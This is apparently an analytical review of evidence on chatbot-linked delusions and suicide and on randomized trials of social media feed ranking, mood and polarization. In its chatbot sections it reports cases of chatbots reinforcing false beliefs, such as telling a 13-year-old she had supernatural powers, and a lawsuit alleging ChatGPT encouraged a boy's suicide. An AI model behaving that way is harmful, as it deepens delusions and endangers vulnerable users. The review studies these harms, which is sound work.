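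| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations in which a user seemed to have adopted a false belief or acted on one | Claude conversations | 8 days | 0.048% |
| Danish records | Patients with possibly harmful chatbot use | Psychiatric patients | 2.8 years | 0.07% |
| Bergson and colleagues | Patients whose psychosis worsened with chatbot use | Mental health patients | 3.4 years | 0.013% |

Three of these rates are close to 0.07% only by coincidence. OpenAI counted people who seemed unwell in one week, whatever the cause. The Danish researchers counted patients whom a chatbot may have harmed during a period of almost three years, and most of them had neither delusions nor mania. At most 15 of them had either, a rate of about 0.03%.

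Bergson and colleagues write that their 0.013% "converges with" OpenAI's figures of 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages. The user figure is about five times as large as theirs. The message figure is closer, but it would fall if healthy users wrote twice as many messages, even if nobody's health changed.

They also describe the 0.013% as the rate among people diagnosed with psychosis, but they divided by everyone in mental health care, including people with anxiety or depression. If 1 in 20 of the 215,712 patients had a psychotic disorder, the rate among those patients would be 28 in about 10,800, or 0.26%, which is 20 times the published figure.

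The hospital rates are also per patient, not per chatbot user. A Danish patient whose last appointment was in October 2022 counts toward the 53,974, although ChatGPT did not launch until the end of November. To calculate a rate per user, researchers would have to know how many patients use chatbots and how many of the people who come to harm ever reach a psychiatrist. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* notes that even estimates of how many patients use chatbots for mental health are largely absent.

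The same harm can have very different rates depending on whether one counts users, patients or conversations. Suppose a chatbot severely harms 100 of its one million users in a year, as in case B, and all 100 are among the 50,000 users who are psychiatric patients. The harm then affects 0.01% of users and 0.2% of patients. If each user had 50 conversations that year, and each harmed user had five dangerous ones, the harm would appear in 0.001% of conversations.

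People in a delusional spiral may have far more than five dangerous conversations each. The 19 users whose logs appear in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* had 4,761 conversations, or about 250 each, with a total of 391,000 messages. If the 100 harmed users each had 250 dangerous conversations, the rate per conversation would be about 0.05%, or 50 times higher, even though the number of people harmed would be the same. Because one person can have many such conversations, nobody can tell from the Claude study whether its 720 conversations came from 720 people or far fewer.

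### Age and sex

People often describe the victims as young, isolated or mentally ill. Besides the hospital records, two collections of cases give some idea of who they are. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* covers 185 reports that people sent to a support group called the Human Line Project. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) reviews 71 news articles about 36 cases.

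| | Median age | Under 18 | Male | Psychiatric history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 Vanderbilt patients | 27.5 | Youngest was 17 | 68% | 57% had an earlier psychiatric hospital stay |
| 38 Danish patients | 28 | Not reported | 61% | All were psychiatric patients |
| 185 support-group reports | 35 | 7% | 69% of the 80 with a recorded sex | 32% had an earlier diagnosis |
| 71 news articles | Not reported | 30% of articles | 72% of articles | 17% of articles mention one explicitly |

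Most of the people in the first three rows were adults, typically in their late twenties or thirties. They were not especially young for the groups they came from. The median age was 28 for the 38 possible Danish cases and 27 for all the Danish patients. At Vanderbilt, patients with harmless chatbot use had a median age of 29. Patients who had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use were older, with a median age of 36.5. This difference suggests that the cases are fairly young partly because chatbot users are young.

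The news coverage gives a different impression. Nineteen of the 21 articles about minors described a death, compared with 17 of the 35 about adults aged 18 to 64. But these figures count articles, so a case that five outlets covered counts five times. Of the 45 articles for which the reviewers recorded whether there was legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit. Only one article relied mainly on police or medical documents. Newspapers are much more likely to cover a lawsuit by bereaved parents than an adult's two-week stay in a psychiatric ward.

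In one of the best-known suits, the parents of a 16-year-old boy in California sued OpenAI in 2025 over his death. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports their allegation that ChatGPT encouraged him to take his own life.

The medical literature also includes cases in minors. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl in London who came to hospital with grandiose delusions and auditory hallucinations. Over three months, she had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot, which had suggested that she had supernatural powers. She had also gone a week without sleep and had cold symptoms and a slight fever, so the chatbot was not the only possible explanation.

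Such cases can't give a rate of severe harm among minors, and OpenAI did not break down its weekly estimates by age. There are better data on how many young people are exposed. In November 2025, McBain and colleagues surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 and found that 19.2%, corresponding to about 8 million people, had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. A similar survey a year earlier found 13.1%, though its wording was slightly different. About 92% of those who had asked for advice called it somewhat or very helpful. The survey didn't measure whether any of them came to harm.

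Men and boys are overrepresented more consistently than young people are. In Denmark, 61% of the possible cases were male, compared with 48% of all patients. The reason isn't obvious, since girls and young women in the American survey were more likely than boys and young men to ask chatbots for mental health advice. It may partly be that men and boys use chatbots more heavily or are more likely to tell a doctor about them. At Vanderbilt, 15 of the 17 patients with harmless chatbot use were men, a higher proportion than in the AI psychosis group.

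### Psychiatric history and first episodes

The Danish and Vanderbilt researchers searched psychiatric records, so they could only find psychiatric patients. The support-group reports had no such restriction, but their figure of 32% with an earlier diagnosis is probably too low. It combines first-hand accounts, 55% of which mentioned a diagnosis, with accounts from relatives and friends, 9% of which did. The form for relatives and friends didn't ask about diagnosis, so many of them may have left it out. News reports are even less complete. In more than half of the articles, the reviewers could not tell whether the person had a history of mental illness.

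A history of psychosis was much less common than a history of some other mental illness. Only 8% of the people who reported their own harm mentioned an earlier psychotic disorder. At Vanderbilt, 17 of the 28 patients with AI psychosis (60.7%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 patients with harmless chatbot use and 8 of the 28 who merely had delusions about AI.

Most of the 17 patients in a first episode were not new to psychiatry. All but three of the 28 patients with AI psychosis had a history of taking psychiatric medication, so at least 14 of the 17 must have had one. By the same arithmetic, at least five of the 17 had been in a psychiatric hospital before. Many of them seem to have been treated for something else, such as depression, before becoming psychotic for the first time. Alternatively, some of the records may include medication prescribed during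 the episode itself.

Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be particularly vulnerable to a chatbot early in a psychotic illness, when their unusual beliefs are still forming. This is plausible, but the groups are small. Clinicians may also ask more about recent habits when a patient first develops psychosis, so equally harmful chatbot use by someone who has had schizophrenia for 20 years may go unrecorded.

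If the pattern is real, it makes the people at risk harder to identify in advance. An enriched trial that recruited only people with a history of psychosis would have missed 17 of the 28, as would a warning that psychiatrists gave only to patients with a known psychotic disorder. A broader rule, such as any past use of psychiatric medication, would have included 25 of the 28, but also 16 of the 17 patients whose chatbot use was harmless. Chatbot companies also usually have no access to medical records.

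Researchers could instead use a questionnaire to screen for early symptoms. Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, gave a standard screening test for psychosis risk to an online sample of Americans aged 18 to 25. Of the 846 who had used a chatbot, 28% scored above the threshold. Most people who score above such a threshold never develop psychosis. If severe harm affects 1 user in 10,000, the test would at that rate flag about 2,800 people for every case, even if all the cases were among those flagged.

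The researchers found that the 28% were no more likely than the low-risk group to have tried a chatbot, but 22% of them used one several times a day, compared with 10% of the low-risk group. They were also more likely to think of a chatbot as a therapist or a friend. Depending on the question, between 13% and 31% of them reported an experience that resembled a delusion about AI, or a use of AI that might sustain one. Providers can at least observe how often someone uses their product. But more than half of the people who used a chatbot several times a day were in the low-risk group, so heavy use alone can't identify the people at risk.

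### Isolation

There is little evidence that the people who come to severe harm were isolated beforehand. In 57% of the support-group reports, the person became socially isolated, but the researchers recorded this as an outcome of the episode. Many of the reports of isolation also came from relatives and friends, who were asked directly on their form whether the person had withdrawn from others. About 84% of their accounts mentioned isolation, compared with 31% of first-hand accounts.

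Only 56 of the 185 reports gave the person's relationship status, and in 48 of those the person was married or had a partner. This can't show that isolation is rare among victims, because partners sent in 27 of the reports, and someone with no family or friends has nobody to send one. Married people can also be lonely, and none of the reports included a measure of loneliness from before the person began using a chatbot. Companionship was the most common reason for using the chatbot, but it applied in only 20% of cases.

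Sharma and colleagues used their model to estimate how much human support users had. Among users who appeared moderately or severely vulnerable, most had partial support, such as a therapist from whom they hid some of their symptoms, and more had strong support than had none. Among users who depended heavily on Claude, about a quarter had no working support, because the people who might have helped were absent or estranged, or the user had rejected them. The model inferred all this from single conversations, in which people may complain about their families without mentioning friends who support them.

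Someone with plenty of support can also hide the problem from everyone around them. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* is about Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in February 2025, aged 29. She was living with her parents, one of whom is a psychologist who studies depression, and she had a close friend and a therapist. According to her mother, none of them knew she was suicidal. Months later, her friend found a conversation of nearly 1,800 pages in which she had told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts.

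The death and the conversation are documented. ChatGPT suggested a therapist and a crisis line, though it is unclear whether she contacted the line. Her mother believes the chatbot kept her from confiding in other people and that she might otherwise be alive. Nobody can check that belief, and the family did not sue.

This kind of secrecy may be common, at least about chatbot use. McBain and colleagues found that 63% of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody, and only 16% had told a trusted adult. Many may have had little to hide. Still, a doctor who wanted to find patients like Rottenberg would have to ask directly about chatbots and suicidal thoughts, because asking whether she lived alone would have suggested that she was safe.

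## Measuring the average effects of ranked feeds

Research on severe chatbot harm relies mostly on case records, but researchers have tested ranked feeds in large randomized trials. These trials are good at measuring average shifts in mood and political attitudes. Some of their results seem to conflict, mainly because the trials changed different things. Some removed access to a platform, some replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one, and some kept the ranking but changed how often people saw certain kinds of posts.

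Suppose a woman's cousin often posts insults about the party she votes for. If she deactivates her account, she stops seeing the insults and everything else on the platform. If she switches to a chronological feed, she still sees the insults, because she follows her cousin. If researchers filter insults out of her feed, she still sees nearly everything else.

A platform could also lower people's mood in ways that have little to do with ranking, for instance by encouraging them to compare themselves with their friends. A trial that varies access to the platform therefore can't establish that the algorithm caused any harm it finds, and the platform could still be harmful even if a trial of ranking finds no effect.

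### Leaving the platform

Allcott and colleagues ran the largest trial of access, working with Meta before the 2020 US election. It included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all of whom spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform and were willing to leave it for $25 a week. The researchers randomly chose 27% of them to stay away for six weeks and paid them $150. The rest stayed away for only the first week and received $25. Both groups therefore knew they were in a study about quitting, which made it less likely that one group would give more positive answers to please the researchers.

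Afterwards, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks, and the researchers combined the three answers into an index of emotional state. Leaving Facebook improved the index by 0.060 SD and leaving Instagram by 0.041 SD. The Facebook effect would move a typical user from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Averaged over both platforms and all three feelings, the change was equivalent to about 4 people in 100 moving one step up the answer scale, for example from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often".

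For comparison, the researchers cite a review of 419 trials of psychological interventions, such as cognitive behavioral therapy and mindfulness, which improved well-being by 0.27 SD on average. Leaving Facebook had 22% of that effect and leaving Instagram had 15%. (The paper gives these two percentages in the wrong order.)

A trial needs to be very large to detect effects this small. The Facebook trial had 19,857 people, with 27% in one group and 73% in the other, so the standard error of the difference is √(1/5,361 + 1/14,496), or 0.016 SD. The smallest effect it had an 80% chance of detecting is 2.8 times that, or about 0.045 SD before any statistical adjustment. The Facebook estimate is above this limit, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.03 to 0.09 SD. The limit for the smaller Instagram trial is about 0.05 SD, which is above its estimated effect.

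The Instagram result is also not significant after correction for multiple tests. The study had 61 main outcomes, most of them political. Even if quitting had no effect on any of them, about three would probably be significant at the 5% level. The researchers therefore calculated a q-value for each result, which estimates the share of false positives among all results at least that strong, and set the limit at 0.05. The q-value was 0.002 for Facebook and 0.139 for Instagram. The Instagram trial was too small to detect an effect of 0.041 SD reliably, so the non-significant result is only weak evidence that Instagram is harmless. The estimated effect was larger for women under 25.

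There are other reasons for caution. The people who left for six weeks received $125 more than the others, which may have cheered some of them up. They also knew they had quit and may have expected to feel better. By chance, those who left Facebook for six weeks started out in a worse emotional state than the control group, so the researchers had to adjust for this. They were also about two percentage points more likely to answer the final survey, although the Facebook result held up when the researchers accounted for that.

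Participants who quit a platform also moved most of that time to other apps. Software on some participants' phones showed that people who left Facebook used it for 37 fewer minutes a day, but their total phone use fell by only 9 minutes. Those who left Instagram freed up 20 minutes a day and spent essentially all of it on other apps, including TikTok and YouTube. If every app lowered mood by the same amount per minute, a trial like this would find that leaving Instagram had no effect. The 0.041 SD therefore measures how much worse Instagram is than the apps people used instead.

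Seven earlier trials in which people gave up social media for at least a week found an average improvement of 0.11 SD, almost twice the Facebook estimate. The largest effect, 0.47 SD, came from one of the smallest trials, with 140 people. The typical earlier trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.2 SD or more. When the true effect is much smaller, a trial will usually reach significance only if chance has exaggerated its result. If journals are more likely to publish significant results, the earlier average is probably too high.

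Most research on social media and mood isn't randomized. Allcott and colleagues tried two common non-randomized methods on their own data, comparing people who used the platform different amounts and following the same people over time. The results differed from the experiment's in unpredictable directions, and some had the wrong sign.

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues report the political results of the same trial in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*. Leaving either platform reduced political participation, mostly online. It had almost no effect on affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than the opposing one. Leaving Facebook may have slightly reduced support for Donald Trump, but the result didn't meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

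### Switching ranking on or off

During the same election, Guess and colleagues, also working with Meta, replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users. They reported in 2023 that these users spent less time on the platforms and saw a substantially different mix of political posts, but that their polarization and political attitudes did not detectably change. Ranking may have no effect on politics, or it may have already changed these users before the study, and three months without it may not have been enough to change them back.

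*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of switching to a ranked feed and of switching away from one. In 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, so the researchers didn't need the company's help. They recruited active US users through the polling firm YouGov, asked which feed each person already used, and paid everyone to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed and 3,759 the ranked one. About half of each group switched to the other feed.

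| Outcome | Effect of switching ranking on | Effect of switching ranking off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 SD | −0.06 SD (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 SD | +0.02 SD (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 SD | 0.00 SD |
| Low well-being | +0.03 SD (not significant) | +0.01 SD (not significant) |

Among people who had started on the chronological feed, 25% of those who switched to the ranked one called the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who didn't switch. About 41% held a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33%.

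Three times as many people had ranking switched off as had it switched on, so a small sample doesn't explain the lack of change when it was switched off. If switching ranking off reversed the effect of switching it on, conservative views should have fallen by 0.12 SD. The published p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.03 to +0.06 SD, which rules out a fall that large.

The result for well-being is less conclusive. Switching ranking on could have improved well-being by up to about 0.04 SD or worsened it by up to about 0.10 SD. That range includes harm larger than the benefit that Allcott and colleagues found from leaving Facebook. The evidence that switching ranking off didn't help much is stronger, since an improvement of more than about 0.03 SD is unlikely.

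Gauthier and colleagues think the asymmetry comes from the accounts people follow. The ranked feed includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Compared with the same person's chronological feed, it showed about 20% more conservative posts, 3% more liberal ones and 27% more posts by political activists, but 58% fewer posts by news organizations. After seeing this mix, some people who had switched ranking on began to follow conservative activists. The chronological feed also shows posts from followed accounts, so these activists' posts would still appear after ranking was switched off.

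To check this explanation, the researchers examined participants' chronological feeds at the end of the experiment, whichever feed they had been using. Posts by conservative accounts were 60% more common in the chronological feeds of people who had switched ranking on than in those of people who had never left the chronological feed. This difference did not exist before the experiment. Among people who had started with ranking, switching it off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed. These results support the explanation well, although the feed data came from only the 599 participants who ran a browser extension at the end.

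The experiment's main weakness is that its two halves involved different kinds of people. Ranking was the default on X, so anyone on the chronological feed had chosen it. These users were slightly older and more likely to be white and to have a college degree. Reweighting the groups to match on such characteristics didn't change the results, but people who seek out a setting may also want more control over what they see, and may react differently when they lose it. A more direct test would switch ranking on for a group of users and then switch it off for half of them.

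The shift was conservative because of what X promoted in 2023, and another platform's ranking could push people the other way or not at all. The effect seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly moved, but the sample was too small to be sure. If a platform's ranking moved people on the left further left and people on the right further right, the shifts could cancel out in the average.

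Because of this asymmetry, a company that switches off its ranking for some existing users and sees no change in their politics can't conclude that ranking never affected them. It would learn more by randomly assigning some new users to a chronological feed from the day they join.

### Changing which posts people see

Although neither switch on X changed affective polarization, researchers have changed it by targeting particular posts. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), later published in *Science*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to rearrange people's ranked feeds on X as they loaded. A language model flagged political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hostility toward the other party and support for political violence.

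The study followed 1,256 people for ten days. The researchers left the feeds alone for the first three days. Over the next seven, the extension changed the feeds of about half the participants in each of two experiments. In one, with 727 people, it pushed flagged posts far down the feed. In the other, with 529 people, it added about 11 flagged posts a day.

The day after their experiment ended, participants rated their feelings toward the opposing party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). People who had seen fewer flagged posts were 2.1 points warmer than their control group, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06. People who had seen more were 2.5 points colder, with an interval of 0.17 to 4.79. Each interval nearly includes zero, but the two experiments support each other because they moved feelings in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. The first experiment's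 effect was small given that it cut people's exposure to such posts by 91%. The researchers didn't test whether either effect lasted.

The extension also placed short surveys in the feed. While scrolling, people who saw fewer flagged posts reported about 5 points less anger and about 4 points less sadness on a 100-point scale. When the researchers asked about emotions again after the experiment, they found no significant difference. A feed can therefore make people angrier while they scroll without changing how they later say they felt, so a trial that relies on a final survey could miss the effect.

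Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a larger and longer test of the same kind. They held a competition for ranking systems that might be good for society, chose three entries and added two systems of their own. During and after the 2024 US election campaign, a browser extension applied one of the five systems to each treated participant's Facebook, X and Reddit feeds. One system moved compassionate or thoughtful posts up and hostile ones down, and another added stories from a politically varied set of news outlets. The analysis covers 9,386 people, including a control group that kept the platforms' usual ranking.

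On average, the five systems reduced affective polarization by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's feelings toward the two parties, each rated from 0 to 100, narrowed by about 1.5 points. The researchers estimate that this gap has been growing by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the reduction equals about two and a half years of growth. The two systems described above had the largest effects, at 0.042 and 0.044 SD, but the trial was too small to tell whether they were really better than the others. Participants also rated their experience on the platforms 0.038 SD lower.

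The trial found no effect on well-being, but it could easily have missed an effect of 0.05 SD. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, although the researchers had planned for up to 12,000. With that many people, a simple comparison of the treated and control groups could reliably detect only differences of about 0.10 SD or more. The analysis could detect smaller differences because it also used each person's earlier answers, but this helps most with outcomes that change slowly, such as feelings about political parties, and less with mood.

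In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to use an extension that hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit. It hid anything that at least a third of human raters would probably find toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful. This cut the toxic share of what people saw from about 8% to less than 0.1%. Surprisingly, after six weeks, the extension users' symptoms of anxiety and depression were 0.15 SD worse than the control group's.

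The depression score rose by 1.0 point on a 27-point scale, and the anxiety score rose by 0.7 points on a 21-point scale. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms of depression or anxiety rose by 12 percentage points. About 31% of participants had symptoms that severe at the start. If symptoms followed a bell curve and everyone's had worsened by 0.15 standard deviations, the share would have risen by only 5 or 6 points. Some people may therefore have worsened much more than others, but the true increase in the share could be anywhere from about 5 to 19 points.

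Part of the control group used an extension that hid posts at random, at about the same rate. This had no effect on symptoms, so losing posts does not by itself explain the harm. The researchers suspect that many toxic posts come from friends or political allies, and that people feel left out when those posts are hidden. Loneliness rose by 0.34 SD. The harm was larger for people who mainly used Facebook or X than for those who mainly used Reddit, where people follow topics more than friends.

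The result needs to be replicated before anyone designs a moderation policy around it. The main analysis includes only 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled, and the confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 0.25 SD. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being in a larger sample, although they used a different questionnaire and most of their systems didn't target toxic posts. Still, an evaluator shouldn't assume that removing unpleasant posts improves mental health. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, people felt less angry while scrolling when they saw fewer hostile posts. Both findings could be true if those posts annoy people in the moment but also keep them in touch with others.

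### Attention

There is very little randomized evidence that ranked feeds damage people's ability to concentrate. None of the trials described above tested this. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues came closest, because the depression questionnaire they used included one question about trouble concentrating, but it was not among the three questions with the largest increases.

Most of the evidence is correlational. PsyPost's *Large meta-analysis links TikTok and Instagram Reels to poorer cognitive and mental health* describes a review in which people who watched more short videos tended to have shorter attention spans and poorer impulse control. The videos may have caused these problems, but easily distracted people may also be more likely to watch short videos.

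Some studies look at what happens immediately after scrolling. San Diego State University (2025) describes a study of whether watching a series of TikTok videos makes it harder to focus on reading. Even if researchers randomly assigned people to scroll first, a study like this would measure an effect that might last only a few minutes. It couldn't show whether years of scrolling weaken concentration.

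"Attention" can also mean what people notice. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) reordered posts in saved screenshots of Reddit to study how a post's position affects the attention it receives. The study is relevant to how ranking influences what people read, but it doesn't measure their ability to concentrate on something else.

*Impact of Short-Form Videos on Screentime and Sleep* (Agarwal and Ananthakrishnan, 2026) uses detailed smartphone data to examine screen time and sleep after people start using TikTok. It notes that causal evidence on how short videos affect behavior is still limited. To test concentration directly, researchers could randomly limit some people's use of short videos for several weeks, then give everyone the same reading test when nobody had just been scrolling.

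### What these trials miss

The trials estimate fairly precisely what happens when some adults change their feeds for a few weeks or months, but the public debate is mostly about people who grow up with ranked feeds among others who use them.

| Trial | Time between the change and the final survey | Who could take part |
|---|---|---|
| Allcott and colleagues | 6 weeks, compared with 1 week off for the control group | US adults on the platform at least 15 minutes a day who would leave for $25 a week |
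| Gauthier and colleagues | About 7 weeks | US residents who used X at least several times a month |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 7 days | US adults who identified with a party and saw enough political posts on X |
| Stray and colleagues | About 3 to 4 months | Adults who did at least 30% of their social media use on a computer |
| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues | 6 weeks | English-speaking US residents who used Chrome on a computer |

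None of these trials can measure the effect of ten years of exposure. A small effect could accumulate over that time, or people could get used to the feed and recover. Allcott and colleagues note that psychological distress among Americans aged 18 to 24 rose by 0.37 SD between 2008 and 2022, and that leaving Instagram had an effect about 17% as large in this age group. They warn that this doesn't mean Instagram caused 17% of the increase. A trial in which some people spend five extra weeks without an app can't measure the effect of a whole generation adopting it.

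Some evidence comes from whole communities. Facebook opened to US colleges one after another in 2004 and 2005, so Braghieri and colleagues could compare students at colleges that already had it with students at colleges that didn't. Allcott and colleagues report that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 SD, about 40% more than the effect they found for deactivation. The effect might be larger because everyone joined at once, but the students were also younger than most people in the deactivation trial, and the site was very different. It had no news feed, so ranking can't explain the harm.

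The evidence on how ranking itself affects whole communities comes from models. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) modeled what would happen if every user switched to a chronological feed. In the model, political debate became less divided into separate camps, an effect that a trial of individual users can't detect. But the model describes how the network is connected and doesn't show whether people would like their opponents any better.

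A change across a whole platform could also affect what people post. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* argues that its ranking systems would have larger effects if a platform adopted them. Less polarized users might share less polarizing posts, and journalists and politicians might write differently if outrage no longer got them to the top of the feed. A platform could also change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, which the extension couldn't do. These predictions are reasonable, but the trial didn't test them. Some of the Challenge's team members are now building ranking software for Bluesky, a smaller social network.

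The trials also provide almost no evidence about children. Most admitted only adults, and the average age was about 50 in the X switching experiment and 41 in the toxicity experiment. The planned trial with pupils aged 12 to 15 in Bradford should help, although it limits how long they can use social media and doesn't change how their feeds are ranked.

Finally, people who refuse to take part may be affected differently from those who agree. Only about 6% of the people who clicked on Meta's Facebook invitation agreed to leave the platform for the payment on offer and completed the enrollment survey. The study excluded anyone who wanted more than $25 a week. Some of those people may rely on Facebook for company or work, so leaving might make them feel worse. Others may use it compulsively and have the most to gain from a break. The researchers could adjust for how much time participants spent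 on Facebook, but not for how hard they would find it to leave.

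## Checking whether feeds also harm a few severely and chatbots shift everyone slightly

A smaller body of evidence covers severe harm to a few feed users and slight changes in ordinary chatbot users, the reverse of the usual pattern.

### How an average can hide severe losses

In a 2021 essay in The Conversation, Bak-Coleman tried to explain why surveys found that social media had little effect on well-being while journalists, parents and Meta's own leaked research described serious harm. He argued that both could be right, because the approval and company most users get from Instagram could mask harm to a lonely or depressed minority. He compared the focus on averages to an old defense of tobacco, that most people who have smoked a cigarette don't die of lung cancer.

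Suppose a feed raises the mood of 950,000 users by 0.05 SD and lowers the mood of another 50,000 by 1 SD. The gains and losses almost cancel, so the mean falls by only 0.0025 SD. A trial would need about 2.5 million people per group to detect that change. The table also includes a case where the harmed minority is a tenth as large. In both cases, all the harmed users are from the unhappier half.

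| | 50,000 people harmed | 5,000 people harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the mean of all users | −0.0025 SD | +0.045 SD |
| Change in the mean of the happier half | +0.05 SD | +0.05 SD |
| Change in the mean of the unhappier half | −0.055 SD | +0.04 SD |

Researchers could detect the larger minority by comparing the two halves, whose means move apart by about 0.105 SD. A trial the size of the Facebook deactivation trial would have roughly a 90% chance of finding a gap that big. Allcott and colleagues made this comparison and found no significant difference between people who started out happier and people who started out unhappier, on either Facebook or Instagram. (An earlier, smaller Facebook experiment, by two of the same researchers, had found that unhappier people benefited more from leaving.)

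This result is evidence against a large harmed minority, or at least against one that recovers within a few weeks of quitting, but it is little evidence against a small one. If 5,000 people were harmed, the two halves would differ by only 0.01 SD, and the trial would almost certainly not have detected this difference. The average user would also be slightly happier with the feed than without it, so a company could truthfully report a benefit.

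Bak-Coleman also noted that survey scales are coarse at the bottom. On a scale from one to five, a "one" might come from someone who has just had a minor breakup or from someone in danger of suicide. Likewise, a participant in the deactivation trial who already felt depressed "all of the time" had no worse answer to give, so the survey couldn't record any further decline.

Feeds could have a small average effect and still severely harm a few people, but showing that they do requires evidence about the people who might be among those few.

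### Who sees false and extreme content

Some of that evidence concerns what people see. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on false and inflammatory posts, found that most users see very little of this material and a small fringe sees a great deal. In the second half of 2020, 6.3% of YouTube users accounted for 79.8% of exposure to extremist channels. Around the 2016 US election, 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposure to links from dubious websites. In a study covering 2016 to 2019, less than 1% of Americans consumed 85% of the vaccine-skeptical content.

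On these figures, the top 6.3% on YouTube saw about 59 times as much extremist material per person as the rest. The gap on Twitter was about 400-fold. With gaps this large, an average across all users describes neither group well.

This weakens one reason to expect that feeds harm many users slightly. A ranking rule that applies to everyone still shows different people different posts. Budak and colleagues also point out that the effects of a single exposure on attitudes tend to fade quickly, so they are more likely to build up in people who see such material often. They recommend holding platforms accountable for what happens in this fringe.

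They don't think ranking is the main reason the fringe exists. They read the research as showing that algorithms, on average, push people toward more moderate content and offer extreme content mostly to those who have looked for it. If so, many of the most exposed users would have found similar material without a ranked feed. The same question comes up with chatbots, since a user may already believe in a plot before the conversation starts.

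Exposure also doesn't prove harm, because someone who watches hundreds of extremist videos may have held those views beforehand and may never act on them. Most of the studies classified whole websites or channels instead of individual posts, and most of the data come from the United States. The review deliberately left out mental health, so it doesn't show whether exposure to posts about self-harm or dieting is similarly concentrated.

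### Young women on Instagram

If a harmed minority belongs to a recognizable group, researchers can look for the harm directly in a large trial. Allcott and colleagues divided participants by age and sex and found that leaving Instagram improved the emotional state of women aged 18 to 24 by 0.111 SD, with a p-value of 0.002. The estimates for men and for older women were less than half as large, and none was distinguishable from zero.

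The finding fits a common worry about Instagram, but it is exploratory because the researchers hadn't planned this comparison before the trial. It was one of several they tried on each platform, and they didn't correct the subgroup results for multiple tests. A direct test of whether the four groups differed gave a p-value of 0.062, just short of significance. On Facebook, the effects were instead larger among people over 35, so the trial doesn't suggest that social media in general is worse for the young.

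Even if the result is right, it is an average shift within a smaller group. An effect of 0.111 SD would move a typical young woman from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Every young woman could have felt slightly better, or one in nine could have improved by a full SD while the others didn't change. We can't tell which from the trial's published averages.

### Effects estimated person by person

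Diary studies give a better picture of effects on individuals because they compare each person's good and bad days. In *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent* (2020), Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues asked adolescents about their social media use and mood six times a day for a week. After passive use, such as scrolling without posting, 46% felt better, 44% felt no different and 10% felt worse.

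van der Wal, Beyens and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse platforms, diverse effects*, followed 479 Dutch adolescents aged 14 to 18 for 100 days in 2023. Every evening, participants reported how long they had spent on their three main platforms. They also rated how happy they had felt, how satisfied with themselves and how close to their friends. For 60% of them, heavier use went with worse ratings on at least two of the three questions and better ratings on none. For another 13.6%, it went with a better rating on one question and a worse rating on another.

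Use of TikTok, YouTube and Instagram was associated with worse ratings, while use of Snapchat and WhatsApp was associated with better ratings or no difference. Ranked feeds may explain part of this contrast, because people use TikTok mainly for its ranked feed and WhatsApp mainly for messages.

The 10% and 60% figures seem to measure the same thing, but they differ widely. A third study, which van der Wal and colleagues cite, found that 28% were worse off. Overlapping teams ran all three studies, but the studies covered different periods and platforms and defined a negative effect differently. None of the percentages is a reliable estimate of how many adolescents social media harms.

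Johannes, Masur and colleagues (2024) object to this line of research more generally in *How should we investigate variation in the relation between social media and well-being?* They argue that almost every psychological effect varies from person to person, so finding variation is no discovery. Some of the measured variation is also noise. If social media had no effect on anyone's mood and each adolescent filled in 92 diaries, the average in the Dutch study, each person's correlation between use and mood would still typically differ from zero by about 0.1 by chance. Researchers who counted anything beyond 0.05 in either direction as an effect would classify about 32% of the adolescents as harmed and another 32% as helped. Statistical models that pull extreme estimates toward the group average can reduce this problem.

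Noise produces as many apparent benefits as harms, so it can't explain why 60% had mostly negative results, but reverse causation might. A teenager who had a miserable day may spend the evening on TikTok, and a diary filled in at night would record heavy use and low mood together.

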